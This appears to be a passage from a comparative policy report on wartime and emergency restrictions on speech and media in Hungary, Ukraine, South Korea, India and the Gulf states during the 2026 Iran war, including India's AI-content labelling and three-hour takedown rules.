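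This meant the offence could not be applied to new statements, but it remains in the Criminal Code. Unless parliament repeals the subsection, it will apply again when a special legal order is next declared. The new government has also kept a separate "state of crisis caused by mass migration", in place since 2016, and extended it until 31 December 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) argues that the conditions for it no longer exist. The migration crisis does not activate the scaremongering offence, because the constitution now lists only war, emergency and danger as special legal orders.

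### Ukraine's renewable martial law

President Volodymyr Zelensky declared martial law in Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded, and parliament approved it that same day for 30 days. Extensions since May 2022 have usually lasted 90 days, and parliament approved the eighteenth extension in January 2026. Ukraine also notified the United Nations that it was derogating from several rights, including freedom of expression.

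Martial law allows the authorities to regulate the media, and they did so most visibly on television. From the first day, the main channels pooled their news into a round-the-clock programme called United News, usually known as the telethon. Each broadcasting group produced blocks of several hours, which all the channels showed. In March 2022 Zelensky enacted a decision by the National Security and Defence Council, which he chairs, making a single news platform official policy. The state has helped to pay for the telethon.

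There were good reasons for a shared broadcast in the first weeks of the war. Russian missiles hit Kyiv's television tower on 1 March 2022, and Russian forces replaced Ukrainian channels in the areas they occupied. If one studio lost power or its staff had to take shelter, another could carry on. The shared broadcast also gave people one familiar place to look for evacuation routes and air-raid warnings.

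On 16 March 2022, hackers put a crude AI-generated video of Zelensky on the website of the TV channel Ukraine 24, in which he appeared to tell soldiers to lay down their arms. Officials had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might come, and Zelensky answered it almost at once with a real one. Few people seem to have believed the fake. Later fakes were more realistic. In autumn 2025, AI clips of Ukrainian soldiers crying or surrendering spread on TikTok and other platforms, and the government's Centre for Countering Disinformation publicly identified them as fabricated. The Ukrainian state has mostly relied on warnings, rebuttals and requests to platforms to deal with AI fakes, and has not needed an AI-specific offence.

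### Reporting on strikes

Ukraine's limits on military reporting were closer to Byron Price's press code than to Hungary's offence. In March 2022 the commander-in-chief issued a list of information that accredited journalists could not disclose, such as troop positions and numbers. The military also asked the media to wait three hours before showing the results of an attack on a civilian site, and twelve hours for a military one. Parliament made it a crime under martial law to publish the movements or locations of Ukrainian forces without authorisation, with longer sentences for people who meant to help the enemy.

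The danger was real, though it is often hard to trace a strike to a particular post. After a missile destroyed the Retroville shopping centre in Kyiv in March 2022, the security service blamed a resident who had posted a TikTok video of military vehicles nearby. But Russia released drone footage that appeared to show a rocket launcher using the site, so Russia may not have needed the TikTok video.

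A rule that delays publication by a few hours is well designed. It keeps the enemy from using footage to correct its aim, then lets the public see what happened. Because the restriction on each item expires even if the war lasts for years, officials cannot use it to hide an air defence failure permanently. The military can still use accreditation and controls on access to the front to limit what reporters see.

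A broader provision, also from March 2022, makes it a crime to justify or deny Russia's armed aggression or present it as lawful, with up to eight years in prison in the most serious cases. It covers opinions about the causes and legality of the war as well as deliberate propaganda for the invading army, which may well be dangerous while the invasion continues. Unlike the ban on disclosing troop movements, it does not depend on martial law, so it will still apply after the fighting ends unless parliament repeals it.

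### The telethon's critics

The most persistent complaint concerns the telethon. In April 2022 three channels, Espreso, Pryamyi and 5 Kanal, disappeared from the national digital broadcasting network. All three had links to the opposition, and Pryamyi and 5 Kanal had links to former president Petro Poroshenko, whom Zelensky defeated in 2019. They stayed available online and through cable and satellite, but lost viewers who relied on an aerial. Opposition politicians accused the government of using the war to silence its rivals. They also complained that they were seldom invited onto the telethon, and the media watchdog Detector Media repeatedly found that the president's party dominated appearances by members of parliament.

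Journalists also objected that the programme had become too optimistic about the war. Viewers apparently agreed. In surveys by the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology, the share who trusted the telethon fell from 69% in May 2022 to 43% in December 2023. The public broadcaster Suspilne left the joint programme in 2024 and returned to producing its own news. By then the security argument for a common broadcast was much weaker, because a programme that fewer than half of viewers trust is a poor defence against disinformation.

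Online and investigative journalism stayed active, and reporters exposed corruption in wartime contracts, but they also faced pressure. In January 2024, secretly filmed footage of staff at the investigative outlet Bihus.Info appeared online, and in February the outlet reported that the security service was behind the filming. That October, the editors of the newspaper *Ukrainska Pravda* accused the president's office of systematic pressure, including attempts to influence advertisers. These cases did not depend on a rule about false news, and repealing the media rules would not have prevented them.

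Many Ukrainians left television for Telegram, a messaging app whose anonymous channels mix air-raid alerts, eyewitness videos and Russian propaganda. In September 2024 the cybersecurity centre of the National Security and Defence Council restricted the app on the work devices of officials, soldiers and staff at critical infrastructure, but the public could still use it. The head of military intelligence had argued that Russian services could gain access to users' messages. This narrow measure targeted spying and did little about false posts. In March 2024 members of parliament had proposed a broader law that would require platforms like Telegram to disclose their ownership and respond to official requests. Critics worried that officials might use such requests against channels that embarrassed them.

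### South Korea's six hours

President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law on television at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December 2024, South Korea's first such declaration in more than forty years. No war or disaster had occurred. Yoon accused the opposition, which controlled the National Assembly, of paralysing the government through impeachments and budget cuts, and claimed to be protecting the country from "anti-state forces".

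General Park An-su, whom Yoon had made martial law commander, issued a decree that took effect at 11 p.m. It prohibited all political activity, including that of the National Assembly, and put all media and publications under the control of the Martial Law Command. It also banned "fake news, manipulation of public opinion and false propaganda" without defining any of these terms. The military could arrest and search violators without a warrant, and they faced up to three years in prison under the Martial Law Act.

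Hungary's offence at least required a false fact and a possible effect on emergency measures, whereas the Korean decree let a general decide what was fake without having to show harm. Yoon's own conduct shows the danger of this. Soldiers went to the National Election Commission that night, and Yoon later justified sending them by questioning the security of its computer systems. Many of his supporters promoted unproven claims of election fraud. Under the decree, a newspaper might have been accused of false propaganda for calling those claims baseless.

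Article 77 of the constitution lets the president restrict the press under martial law, but requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all Assembly members ask. It gives the president no power to suspend the Assembly. Police blocked the gates and soldiers broke into the building, while members climbed over fences and staff barricaded the doors with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members, including 18 from Yoon's own party, were in the chamber, and all of them voted to end martial law. Yoon agreed to lift it at about 4:30 a.m.

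The military never took control of newsrooms, which helped the vote succeed. Television stations kept broadcasting, and the opposition leader Lee Jae-myung streamed his journey to the Assembly and asked citizens to gather there. If the censorship had worked from the first hour, fewer members might have known where to go, and fewer people would have stood between them and the soldiers. Yoon's interior minister, Lee Sang-min, had passed on instructions to cut power and water to several critical news organisations, but nobody carried them out.

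The Assembly impeached Yoon on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court unanimously removed him from office on 4 April 2025. In February 2026 the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Lee Sang-min to seven years in prison. A week later it sentenced Yoon to life for leading an insurrection. Yoon's case was mainly about the use of troops against the Assembly, so it offers little evidence of how courts would judge a ban on fake news that did not interfere with parliament.

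South Korea kept trying to control false news after the episode. In December 2025 the Assembly, led by Lee Jae-myung's now-governing party, passed a law that lets courts award up to five times the damage caused by deliberately spread false or manipulated information. Journalists' groups warned that powerful people could use it to deter reporting. The law is an ordinary statute that courts apply and a later Assembly can amend, but it has no end date.

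### Three parliaments

Like South Korea's Assembly, Hungary's parliament could revoke emergency powers. The enabling act let it withdraw its authorisation at any time, but it never did. The main difference was that Yoon's opponents had a large majority in the Assembly, whereas Orbán's party and its ally had enough seats to pass any law they wanted. The right to revoke emergency powers is a weak check when the legislators who hold it owe their positions to the leader using those powers.

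Regular renewal has the same weakness. Hungary's parliament extended the state of danger several times, and Fidesz let it lapse only when its opponents were about to take over. Ukraine's votes have been more convincing, because members from rival parties supported them and the invasion plainly continued. But members vote on martial law as a whole, so those who want to keep the army's emergency powers and end the telethon can challenge the telethon separately only in arguments over its budget. Parliament could require the government to justify each media restriction every 90 days without putting the country's defence at risk.

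Hungarian voters could replace the majority that had kept extending the state of danger. Ukrainian law forbids national elections under martial law. The ban is understandable when missiles are falling and millions of people have fled, but it means that each extension of martial law also prolongs the terms of the members of parliament who vote for it.

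## India's blocking orders and three-hour AI takedown rule

India's government restricts online content under ordinary law, so there is no emergency for parliament to vote to extend or end, as there was in Hungary, Ukraine and South Korea. During four days of fighting with Pakistan in May 2025, officials ordered X to block thousands of accounts, using a power in force since 2009. In February 2026, as part of new rules on AI-generated content, the government gave platforms three hours to remove unlawful content, down from 36.

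### Two legal routes

Section 69A of the Information Technology Act lets the central government order a platform or internet provider to block content. The order must rest on one of a few listed grounds, which include national security, defence, relations with friendly states and public order, but falsity is not one of them. Refusing to comply is punishable by up to seven years in prison.

In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a different section, which had made it a crime to send "grossly offensive" messages online. The court upheld section 69A because of its safeguards. Human Rights Watch (2026) lists the main ones. Officials must give written reasons, notify the affected user if that person can be identified, and let the user respond. A review committee must then check the orders.

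These safeguards have gaps. In urgent cases, officials may block content first and take the order to a committee within 48 hours. A confirmed order has no end date. The blocking rules also require confidentiality. Human Rights Watch reports that the government issues its orders in secret and that users therefore cannot find out why a post disappeared or contest the decision.

The other route is section 79, which gives platforms safe harbour from liability for what their users post. Under section 79(3)(b), a platform loses this protection if it does not promptly remove content the government has flagged as unlawful. The platform can refuse and defend the post in court, but it has little reason to risk a lawsuit or prosecution over a user's post.

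| | Section 69A | Section 79(3)(b) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | None, though officials can skip the prior hearing in urgent cases | None |
| Who decides | The IT ministry, after a committee of officials examines the request | Courts, and authorised officials in central ministries, state governments and police forces |
| Content covered | Content that threatens a listed interest, such as security or public order | Anything that a law prohibits, including defamation |
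| Pressure on the platform | Prison and fines | Loss of safe harbour |
| Route of appeal | A reply to the committee, if the user hears of the order; a court petition | A court petition |
| End date | None | None |
| What remains | The block, until officials or a court lift it | The same |

### The Sahyog portal

The Home Ministry's cyber crime centre set up a website called Sahyog to send platforms notices under the second route, according to Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026). Central agencies and state governments can use it. The government wrote the system into its IT rules in October 2025. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group in New Delhi, predicted that Sahyog would become "the primary censorship tool" because it is faster than section 69A and involves no hearing or independent committee.

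The rules set some limits. A police officer who sends a notice must hold at least the rank of Deputy Inspector General, and a senior civil servant must check every month that the notices were necessary and proportionate. But this reviewer works for the same government that sent the notices, and a post may have been offline for weeks before the review.

Police may not always respect the rule on rank either. *'Bid to eliminate the messenger'* (Singh, 2026) describes two notices that X forwarded to the freelance journalist Sachin Gupta. One concerned a video of a Hindu nationalist activist announcing he would perform a ritual at an Islamic seminary, and the other a video of Hindu pilgrims blocking a highway. Gupta said that inspectors, who rank well below a Deputy Inspector General, had sent both notices, and that senior officers in the two districts told him they knew nothing about them.

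In another case, two digital rights groups went to the Delhi High Court over takedown notices that X had apparently received from the Delhi police. In November 2026, X told the court that an impostor had sent them, according to webindia123's *Delhi HC disposes of IFF, SFLC pleas* (2026). A platform that must act within three hours has little time to check who sent a notice.

### The May 2025 conflict with Pakistan

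On 22 April 2025, gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, a resort town in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India launched missile strikes on 7 May, and the two countries agreed to a ceasefire three days later.

False content spread on both sides. In one AI-altered video, Pakistan's military spokesman appeared to admit the loss of two fighter jets, and several Indian news outlets reported it as real. An AI-generated picture showed a cricket stadium in Rawalpindi in ruins. Many other fakes did not involve AI. People passed off scenes from the video game *Arma 3* as combat footage, and Indian television channels reported a naval attack on the port of Karachi that had not happened.

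On 8 May X said that the government had ordered it to block more than 8,000 accounts in India, and that its local employees could go to prison if it refused. It said that in most cases officials had not specified which posts broke the law, and that for many accounts they gave no evidence or reasons. X complied, but objected that blocking an entire account also censors future posts. The blocked accounts included those of three news outlets, Maktoob Media, Free Press Kashmir and The Kashmiriyat, and of Anuradha Bhasin, editor of the *Kashmir Times*. On 14 May, four days after the ceasefire, Indian users also lost access to the accounts of China's Xinhua news agency and the Turkish broadcaster TRT World, while the channels that had reported the attack on Karachi stayed on air.

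The government later told parliament that it had blocked more than 1,400 web addresses during the operation. The orders are secret, so outsiders cannot reconcile that figure with X's.

Some blocked outlets came back online, in different ways. Internet providers blocked the website of The Wire, an independent news outlet, on 9 May. The outlet learned that the government objected to its article about a CNN report that Pakistan had shot down one of the Indian air force's French-made Rafale jets. Access returned after The Wire took the article down. At the end of May, India's top military officer acknowledged that the country had lost aircraft, without saying how many. The YouTube channel 4PM, which is critical of the government, was blocked in late April. The government withdrew the blocking order after the channel's editor petitioned the Supreme Court.

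X blocked the news agency Reuters' account in India in July, almost two months after the ceasefire. X said it had received a new order on 3 July covering 2,355 accounts. The government denied issuing a new order, and officials told Indian media that X had belatedly carried out one from the May conflict. The account returned within about a day, after wide publicity. If the officials were right, X blocked a news agency under a wartime order that nobody had cancelled, and an expiry date would have prevented this.

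### The February 2026 rules

The IT ministry issued new rules on AI-generated content on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. The law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026) compared the old and new texts. The rules apply to "synthetically generated information", which means audio, images or video created or altered by computer that show a person or event in a way people would probably take for real. The definition does not cover text alone.

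The definition exempts routine good-faith editing, translation and captions, and teaching materials or documents that are not falsely presented as showing real people or events. It does not exempt satire. An obvious cartoon falls outside the definition anyway because nobody would mistake it for a recording, but a realistic parody of a minister's speech probably falls within it.

Lawful AI-generated content must carry a prominent label or, in audio, an announcement at the start. Where technically feasible, it must also carry permanent metadata with a unique identifier that shows which service made the content. Platforms may not let users remove these markers, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* (2026). Platforms with more than five million registered users in India must ask users whether their uploads are synthetic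 and use technical tools to check the answers.

Platforms must also try to prevent some synthetic content from appearing at all. This includes child abuse material, intimate images shared without consent, forged documents and instructions for obtaining explosives. It also includes false depictions of a person or real event that are likely to deceive. Software can compare an image with a database of known abuse material, but it can't determine whether a video of a riot is false without reliable information about what happened there.

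The same amendment shortened several deadlines:

| Task | Old limit | New limit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove intimate images or impersonations after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve an urgent complaint from a user | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve other complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to any unlawful content, whether it is a deepfake, a genuine photograph or a typed joke. The clause covers information used to commit an unlawful act relating to matters such as state security, public order, contempt of court or defamation, and any other information prohibited by law. In *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content*, Singh (2026) described the limit in August as a proposal for AI-generated content, but it had been in force for all unlawful content since February.

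The labelling duties would probably pass the three-part test more easily than the deadline, since a labelled post stays up. The deadline makes government notices on any subject harder to question, but the government introduced it in a package that most people understood to be about deepfakes.

### The courts' response

Indian courts have stopped the government from deciding which claims about it are false. In 2023 the government amended the IT rules to create a fact-check unit that would identify "fake, false or misleading" content about the central government's business. Platforms that left such content up would risk losing their safe harbour, which protects them from liability for what users post. The comedian Kunal Kamra and several media associations challenged the amendment in the Bombay High Court, where two judges disagreed in January 2024. The government designated the unit that March,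 and the Supreme Court suspended it a day later. In September a third Bombay judge ruled for the challengers, holding that the terms were vague and that the rule violated free speech and equality before the law.

The unit, part of the government's Press Information Bureau, still publishes rebuttals on social media. Under the ruling, the government can argue with its critics, but platforms do not lose their immunity if they ignore the unit's opinion.

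In September 2025 Justice M. Nagaprasanna of the Karnataka High Court dismissed X's challenge to Sahyog. X argues that section 79(3)(b) only describes when a platform loses immunity, and that officials can order removals only under section 69A, with the safeguards the Supreme Court upheld. The judge held that X, as a foreign company, could not rely on the constitutional right to free speech, which is given to citizens, and that *Shreya Singhal* concerned an older set of rules. The second point is open to doubt, because the 2015 judgment also interpreted section 79(3)(b) itself, whose wording has not changed.

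X and DigiPub, an association of online news publishers, appealed to a larger bench, but neither appeal has produced a ruling. On 22 July 2026, the Supreme Court froze both appeals and two similar cases in Bombay while it considered the government's request that it take them over, according to Bar and Bench's *Supreme Court stays High Court cases involving challenge to Centre's Sahyog portal*. Benwal (2026) reports in *Bombay High Court Adjourns Sine Die Petition Filed By Kunal Kamra* that on 11 September the Bombay High Court indefinitely postponed its two cases, one of which is another petition by Kamra.

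The Supreme Court stopped the lawsuits but did not stop the portal. In a separate case about deepfakes, the Gujarat High Court had directed X to join Sahyog, and in August X asked the court to modify that direction (LiveLaw's *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction* (2026)). X could therefore have to use Sahyog before any appeal court decides whether it is lawful, and officials can send thousands of three-hour takedown notices while such a case is pending.

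### The second set of draft rules

In spring 2026 the IT ministry published further draft amendments and invited comments until 29 April. Platforms would have to follow the ministry's advisories, guidelines and codes of practice to keep their safe harbour. Ordinary users who comment on current affairs would come under the same code of ethics as news publishers, and a committee of officials could recommend that they apologise or that a platform remove their posts. Human Rights Watch called on the government to withdraw the whole draft.

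The ministry had not adopted the package by late August, when an official said it might bring in the part on advisories separately (Hindustan Times' *MeitY set to notify portion of IT Rules for stricter compliances* (2026)). That part matters because the ministry could write an advisory in an afternoon, without a parliamentary vote, a committee or a finding about a particular post.

The ministry issued an advisory on 8 October, two days before planned protests in Delhi. According to Business Standard's *Govt asks social media firms to act on unlawful content* (2026), the ministry expressed concern about false, misleading, manipulated or out-of-context information on the protests. It asked platforms to prioritise complaints from the police and other authorised bodies, and to label AI-generated content that purported to show the events. The request for labels was reasonable. But the ministry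 also described the false and misleading information as "unlawful content" that might disturb public order. A post can be out of context without breaking any law, and the Bombay ruling had denied the government the power to penalise platforms for content it considered misleading.

### The government's case for speed

Officials argue, with some reason, that 36 hours was too long because a harmful post had gone viral by then. In 2018, rumours about child kidnappers spread on WhatsApp, and mobs in several Indian states killed more than two dozen people. The video of the Pakistani spokesman reached a large audience within hours, during a conflict between two nuclear powers. Even two hours is a long time for someone whose intimate images are circulating.

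The 2018 killings also show the limits of removal orders. WhatsApp messages are private and encrypted, so no official could have found most of the rumours in time to send a notice. WhatsApp responded by limiting how many chats a user could forward a message to, which slowed rumours without anyone having to judge whether they were true.

The government also says that most removals have little to do with politics. Its Press Information Bureau says most in the past two years concerned financial fraud, child sexual abuse material and offences against women and children. This may well be true, since scams are extremely common. But the same system could still be used against critics, and the government has not published the notices that would let outsiders check.

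Urgency is a good reason to let an official act before a hearing, but not to deny one afterwards. The government could keep its three-hour limit and require a judge or independent panel to confirm each removal within a few days, with the user present. Under Israel's law on foreign broadcasters, every closure at least goes to a district court.

### Satire, opposition posts and protests

Since February 2026, X has told scores of users that it blocked their posts in India. According to Human Rights Watch, many of the posts were satire or came from opposition politicians, and the authorities particularly targeted posts about Prime Minister Narendra Modi.

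The film critic Prashanth Rangaswamy posted a satirical comment on X about a regional party's contradictory positions on a bill to redraw parliamentary constituencies. Within hours, X told him it had restricted the post at the IT ministry's request, Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why*. SFLC.in, a digital rights group, counted 24 blocking orders linked to that bill alone. It is hard to see how his comment could meet any of the grounds for blocking in section 69A.

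Meta's numbers are much larger. It restricted 28,000 pieces of content in India in the first half of 2025, 41,400 in the second half, and 5.44 million in the first half of 2026. Fathima Zahra H (2026), in *Meta’s content restrictions in India surge 131-Fold to 54.4 Lakh*, attributes the jump to the stricter rules and automated compliance. The total does not show how much political speech Meta restricted, and it may include a great deal of fraud. It also does not mean that officials sent millions of notices. Iyer (2026), in *Meta Streamlines State Censorship in India with Automated Takedowns*, reports that Meta has been restricting content without government orders at an unprecedented rate.

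That is a predictable result of the safe harbour rule. A company that has three hours to respond to each notice, and a duty to screen for unlawful synthetic content, will save effort by using error-prone software to remove whatever officials would probably object to. Users whose posts are removed this way have no order to challenge. Raman Kumar, an Instagram user in Delhi, told Surya and Usmani that he had no way to appeal after Meta restricted his video about how a bill reserving seats for women might fail women from disadvantaged castes and tribes. He did not know whether any official had asked for the restriction.

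Google's figures are smaller but directly count government requests. These requests rose by 61% to 4,006 in the first half of 2026, and defamation was the most common reason, according to Free Press Journal's *Digital Content Under Scrutiny* (2026). Section 69A does not allow blocking for defamation, but the rules under section 79 include it, so an official can use a notice to protect a politician's reputation.

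The protests of 2026 drew the most attention to these powers. In May the Chief Justice compared unemployed young people to cockroaches, and a satirical movement called the Cockroach Janta Party formed in response. Its Instagram page gained 24.8 million followers, more than any Indian political party's. The education minister resigned in July after the movement led nationwide demonstrations. A few days before his resignation, the page became temporarily unavailable in India, which the movement's founder blamed on Modi.

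In October the movement and opposition parties called for the Chief Election Commissioner to resign, accusing the authorities of illegally removing 130 million people from the electoral rolls. Police detained thousands of people in Delhi. SFLC.in's *Silencing Digital Dissent* (2026) documents restrictions on posts by journalists, activists and opposition politicians in the same period, and reports that most of the content removed after the youth protests was political. The sample probably exaggerates that share, because journalists are far more likely than fraudsters to complain about losing a post. Even so, the report documents that these restrictions were used against people criticising the conduct of elections.

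It was often unclear who had made the decisions. At the end of October a senior official said the IT ministry was not issuing takedown orders, according to Hindustan Times' *Takedown orders not issued by Meity* (2026). That could be true if the police were sending the notices or Meta was acting alone. Surya and Usmani report that a freedom-of-information request about Sahyog went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to questions sent to the Delhi police.

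The ministry made a concession on 2 December, when it advised platforms to share takedown notices, including the alleged violation, with affected users, according to Hindustan Times' *Tell users about takedown notices* (2026). A user who has the notice can check the sender's rank and take the case to court. But the advisory does not cover orders under section 69A, which the government used for the mass blocking of May 2025.

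### A permanent power used in emergencies

India's constitution provides for emergencies. Indira Gandhi's government proclaimed one in 1975 and made newspapers submit articles to censors. The censorship ended with the emergency in 1977. In May 2025 the government blocked the accounts without proclaiming an emergency, because section 69A already let it do so.

The blocking powers and the three-hour rule are therefore permanent, not emergency measures. No event activates or ends them, so the relevant sign of entrenchment is their use against lawful criticism, rather than whether they have outlasted an emergency. The evidence of such use from 2026 is strong. Permanent powers are also harder to campaign against. Hungarians could demand an end to the state of danger, and Israeli legislators have to vote again when the broadcaster law expires, but Indians who object to a particular block have to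 find out that it exists and then sue.

Individual orders can still be temporary. Before the October protests, the authorities extended an order against Bitchat, a messaging app that works offline over Bluetooth, by three days (Hindustan Times' *MeitY urges platforms to act quickly on misleading content amid protests* (2026)). Restricting a whole messaging app is severe, but officials had to decide again after three days whether they still needed the order. They could put a similar limit on any block justified by public order, since a post that might inflame a crowd now is unlikely to be dangerous a month later.

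## The Gulf states in the 2026 Iran war

The Gulf states arrested people for what they posted, whereas India's government mostly acted against posts and accounts. Iran responded to the American and Israeli strikes of 28 February 2026 by firing missiles and drones at its Gulf neighbours. It launched thousands of attacks on Abu Dhabi, Dubai and Ras Al-Khaimah in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) over several weeks, according to Semafor's *Gulf media crackdown sanitizes images of the war* (2026). Residents filmed interceptions and damage, while other accounts spread fakes such as the one showing the Burj Khalifa on fire.

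By 3 March all six Gulf monarchies had warned people about what they could share. Amnesty International's *Gulf states*, published that June, collects the warnings. Qatar told people to avoid rumours, unverified clips and "sensitive content". The UAE's state security department prohibited photographing or circulating unconfirmed or fabricated content. Bahrain warned against circulating any news "not issued by the Kingdom's official authorities", which covered even accurate reports from foreign newspapers. On 4 March it also banned filming or sharing images of military operations, movements or sites.

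### The Emirati prosecutions

The UAE's attorney-general, Hamad Saif Al Shamsi, ordered two rounds of arrests in mid-March and sent all 35 defendants for expedited trial. The state news agency reported the first ten arrests on 14 March (Aletihad, *UAE Attorney-General orders arrest of 10 defendants for expedited trial*, 2026) and the other 25 the next day. Prosecutors divided the 25 into three groups, and Dubai Eye's *UAE arrests another 25 for posting misleading content online* gives the size of each.

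| Group | People | What prosecutors said they posted | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authentic footage | 12 | Real clips of missiles, interceptions, impacts or watching crowds, with added commentary and sound effects | Panic, exposure of air defences, and material for hostile accounts |
| Fabricated or misplaced footage | 7 | AI-made explosions and missiles, or foreign clips presented as Emirati, often with flags or dates | Misleading the public |
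| Glorifying the enemy | 6 | Praise for a hostile state, its leaders and its attacks | Spreading enemy propaganda against national interests |

Prosecutors accused all three groups of publishing "misleading content" that harmed defence measures and glorified aggression. That description fits the fabricated clips, but it fits the authentic ones only indirectly. WAM reported that prosecutors argued hostile accounts could use the authentic clips to promote misleading narratives. That reasoning makes people who post real footage responsible for what strangers later say about it. The added sound effects are a better reason to call a clip misleading, since the noise of an attack over a quiet scene can deceive viewers. The description does not fit the third group, whose posts expressed opinions.

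At most seven of the 25 defendants had posted anything made with AI, and some of those seven may only have reused foreign footage. The largest group had posted real videos. Yet the Gulf News headline, *UAE refers 25 to fast-track trial over AI videos and security-related misinformation*, listed AI videos first and did not mention real ones.

Officials gave no such breakdown for the first ten defendants. According to Gulf News' *UAE arrests 10 for posting interception videos and fake AI clips*, the defendants had posted real interception footage and AI-generated clips of strikes on landmarks, and some clips included false claims that military facilities had been destroyed. Authorities warned that such content could harm public security "whether real or manipulated". Al Shamsi said that the offences carried at least a year in prison and a fine of at least 100,000 dirhams, about $27,000.

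The law behind the campaign helps explain how it could cover such different posts. According to a May 2026 statement by the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) and other groups, the UAE's 2021 decree-law on rumours and cybercrime punishes publishing or resharing content that contradicts official statements or is likely to "incite public opinion". Prosecutors can show either without proving that the content is false.

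### How many people were arrested

Published totals vary widely because they cover different periods and come from different authorities. Most of the figures below are from Amnesty International, but the figure of 35 expedited trials is from the attorney-general.

| Country | Total | Who supplied it | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qatar | 313 arrests | Authorities | 28 February to 9 March |
| UAE | 35 people sent for expedited trial | Attorney-general | 14 and 15 March |
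| UAE | 109 arrests | Abu Dhabi police | Announced on 20 March |
| UAE | At least 375 arrests | Emirati authorities | 3 March to 8 April |
| Bahrain | 47 arrests | Authorities | 1 to 14 March |
| Bahrain | More than 303 arrests | Bahraini rights groups and activists | Up to 5 May |
| Kuwait | 33 arrests | Government | 1 to 30 March |
| Kuwait | 204 defendants in court rulings | Local media | 23 April, 1 May and 7 May |

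Some reports attribute a figure of 109 for the UAE to the United Nations, but it matches a single police announcement and should not be added to the 375. The 375 may include the attorney-general's 35 defendants, but CPJ and its co-signatories attribute all 375 arrests to the Abu Dhabi police and list the 35 separately, so the national total could be 410.

The higher Bahraini figure covers seven more weeks than the official one and includes people arrested after protests mourning Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Rights groups knew of at least 38 who were later released. Kuwait had many more defendants than announced arrests, perhaps because the ministry did not announce every case or because some defendants were never detained. The court suspended punishment for most of the 204 defendants, acquitted some, and sent 25 to prison, 23 of them for three years.

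Amnesty International counts more than 1,000 arrests in total. The highest figures for the four countries add up to 1,024, but the sum falls to 768 with Bahrain's official count, so Amnesty's total seems to depend on the rights groups' figures for Bahrain. Saudi Arabia and Oman announced no arrests over wartime speech, though Amnesty found at least three foreigners detained for it in Saudi Arabia.

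These counts also miss people who kept quiet because they were afraid. A worker in Saudi Arabia shared photographs of a damaged petrochemical complex and deleted them almost at once. Officials searched his and his colleagues' phones as he left his dormitory. Human Rights Watch's *Gulf States* (2026) argues that phone searches and arrests made it even harder for migrant workers across the region to raise concerns about working conditions.

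### Kuwait's decree-laws

On 15 March Kuwait issued Decree-Law No. 13, whose stated purpose is to protect "the supreme interests of military authorities". It took effect on publication in the official gazette. The law restricts entry to military areas and the sharing of military data, and requires the public to help with military movements. Its ban on false rumours about military bodies applies to information that harms their morale or reputation, according to The Law Reporters' *Kuwait Enacts Anti-terror and Military Protection Laws to Bolster National Security* (2026). The most serious violations can bring life imprisonment.

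The rules on military sites and data resemble ordinary wartime secrecy, but the protection for the armed forces' reputation goes much further. A report that soldiers had shot down a friendly aircraft would harm their reputation whether or not it was accurate, and its author would need the court to accept evidence that the military might refuse to release.

Amnesty International's *Kuwait* (2026) reports that a second law issued that day, Decree-Law No. 47 on terrorism, makes the death penalty mandatory for some wartime false-information offences if they count as terrorist acts and result from spying for a hostile state. People who "endorse" or "glorify" ideas that incite terrorism can be ordered into a rehabilitation programme without a criminal conviction. On 30 March the government designated special courts for state security cases and told them to work quickly. Their appeal rulings are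 final, so defendants cannot go to the Court of Cassation, normally the third level of Kuwait's courts.

Bader Al-Hussainan's case shows how much that missing level can matter. Police arrested the young comedian on 7 March over a Snapchat video in which he and two other men wore military helmets and swapped joke safety tips. In April the first court acquitted all three, though it imposed a fine and probation. The appeal court overturned that decision on 18 June and sentenced each man to three years in prison, according to the Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *Young blogger Bader Al-Hussainan sentenced to three years in prison* (2026).

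### Ahmed Shihab-Eldin

The best-known defendant in Kuwait was Ahmed Shihab-Eldin, a Kuwaiti-American journalist who was visiting family there. According to CPJ's *Press crackdowns in Gulf spike following Iran war, risk becoming permanent*, he had shared a video of an American fighter jet crashing near a US air base. CNN had verified the video, which he had not filmed himself.

Plain-clothes officers arrested Shihab-Eldin on 3 March without a warrant. Prosecutors charged him with spreading false information, harming national security and misusing his mobile phone. His arrest came twelve days before Decree-Law No. 13, so the authorities did not need the new law to detain him. Kuwait later banned the media from publishing details of state security cases under review. A Kuwaiti policy analyst told CPJ that the ban covered his case, which would explain why Kuwaiti media did not report it even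 though foreign media did.

On 23 April a court acquitted him of spreading false information. Amnesty International says the court suspended punishment on two other charges, while CPJ describes the remaining charges as unresolved, including one that could bring ten years in prison. After his release, the government revoked his citizenship and that of his two sisters. In his case, it officially cited a ban on dual nationality. Kuwait had been revoking citizenship on a large scale since 2024, but the timing makes it hard to see this decision as unrelated to his prosecution.

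### How strike footage helps an attacker

Within minutes of a strike, a resident's video can show a missile crew hundreds of kilometres away where its missile landed. Landmarks show the location, and the time of the post helps match the explosion to a particular launch, so the crew can correct its aim. Even a picture of a damaged apartment block may help if the intended target was a radar station a few streets away. Interception videos can reveal where defenders launched their missiles, how many they used and which attacks got through.

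People filming an attack usually cannot judge these risks. A clip that looks harmless may become useful to the enemy once an analyst combines it with many others from the same night. Officials cannot review each video before it spreads, and deleting it an hour later does not help if the enemy has already saved a copy. These are serious arguments for a general ban on live footage during an attack. CPJ, which strongly criticises the Gulf crackdown, accepts that there is "a tangible military logic" to limiting such videos.

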